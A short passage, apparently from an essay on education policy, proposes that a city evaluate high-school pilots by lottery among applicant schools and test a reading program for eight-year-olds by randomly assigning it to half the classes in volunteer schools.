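The city could fix part of this at low cost. High schools have to apply for the pilots, and those that apply probably differ from the others, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the pilots' effects. If more schools apply than there are places, officials could choose among them by lottery and give both groups the same unaided test at the end of the year. For younger pupils, a few schools could volunteer to keep one carefully chosen reading program in a randomly selected half of their classes. Parents would have to agree, and some would refuse. The results would still help answer a question about eight-year-olds that recordings of adults writing essays cannot.
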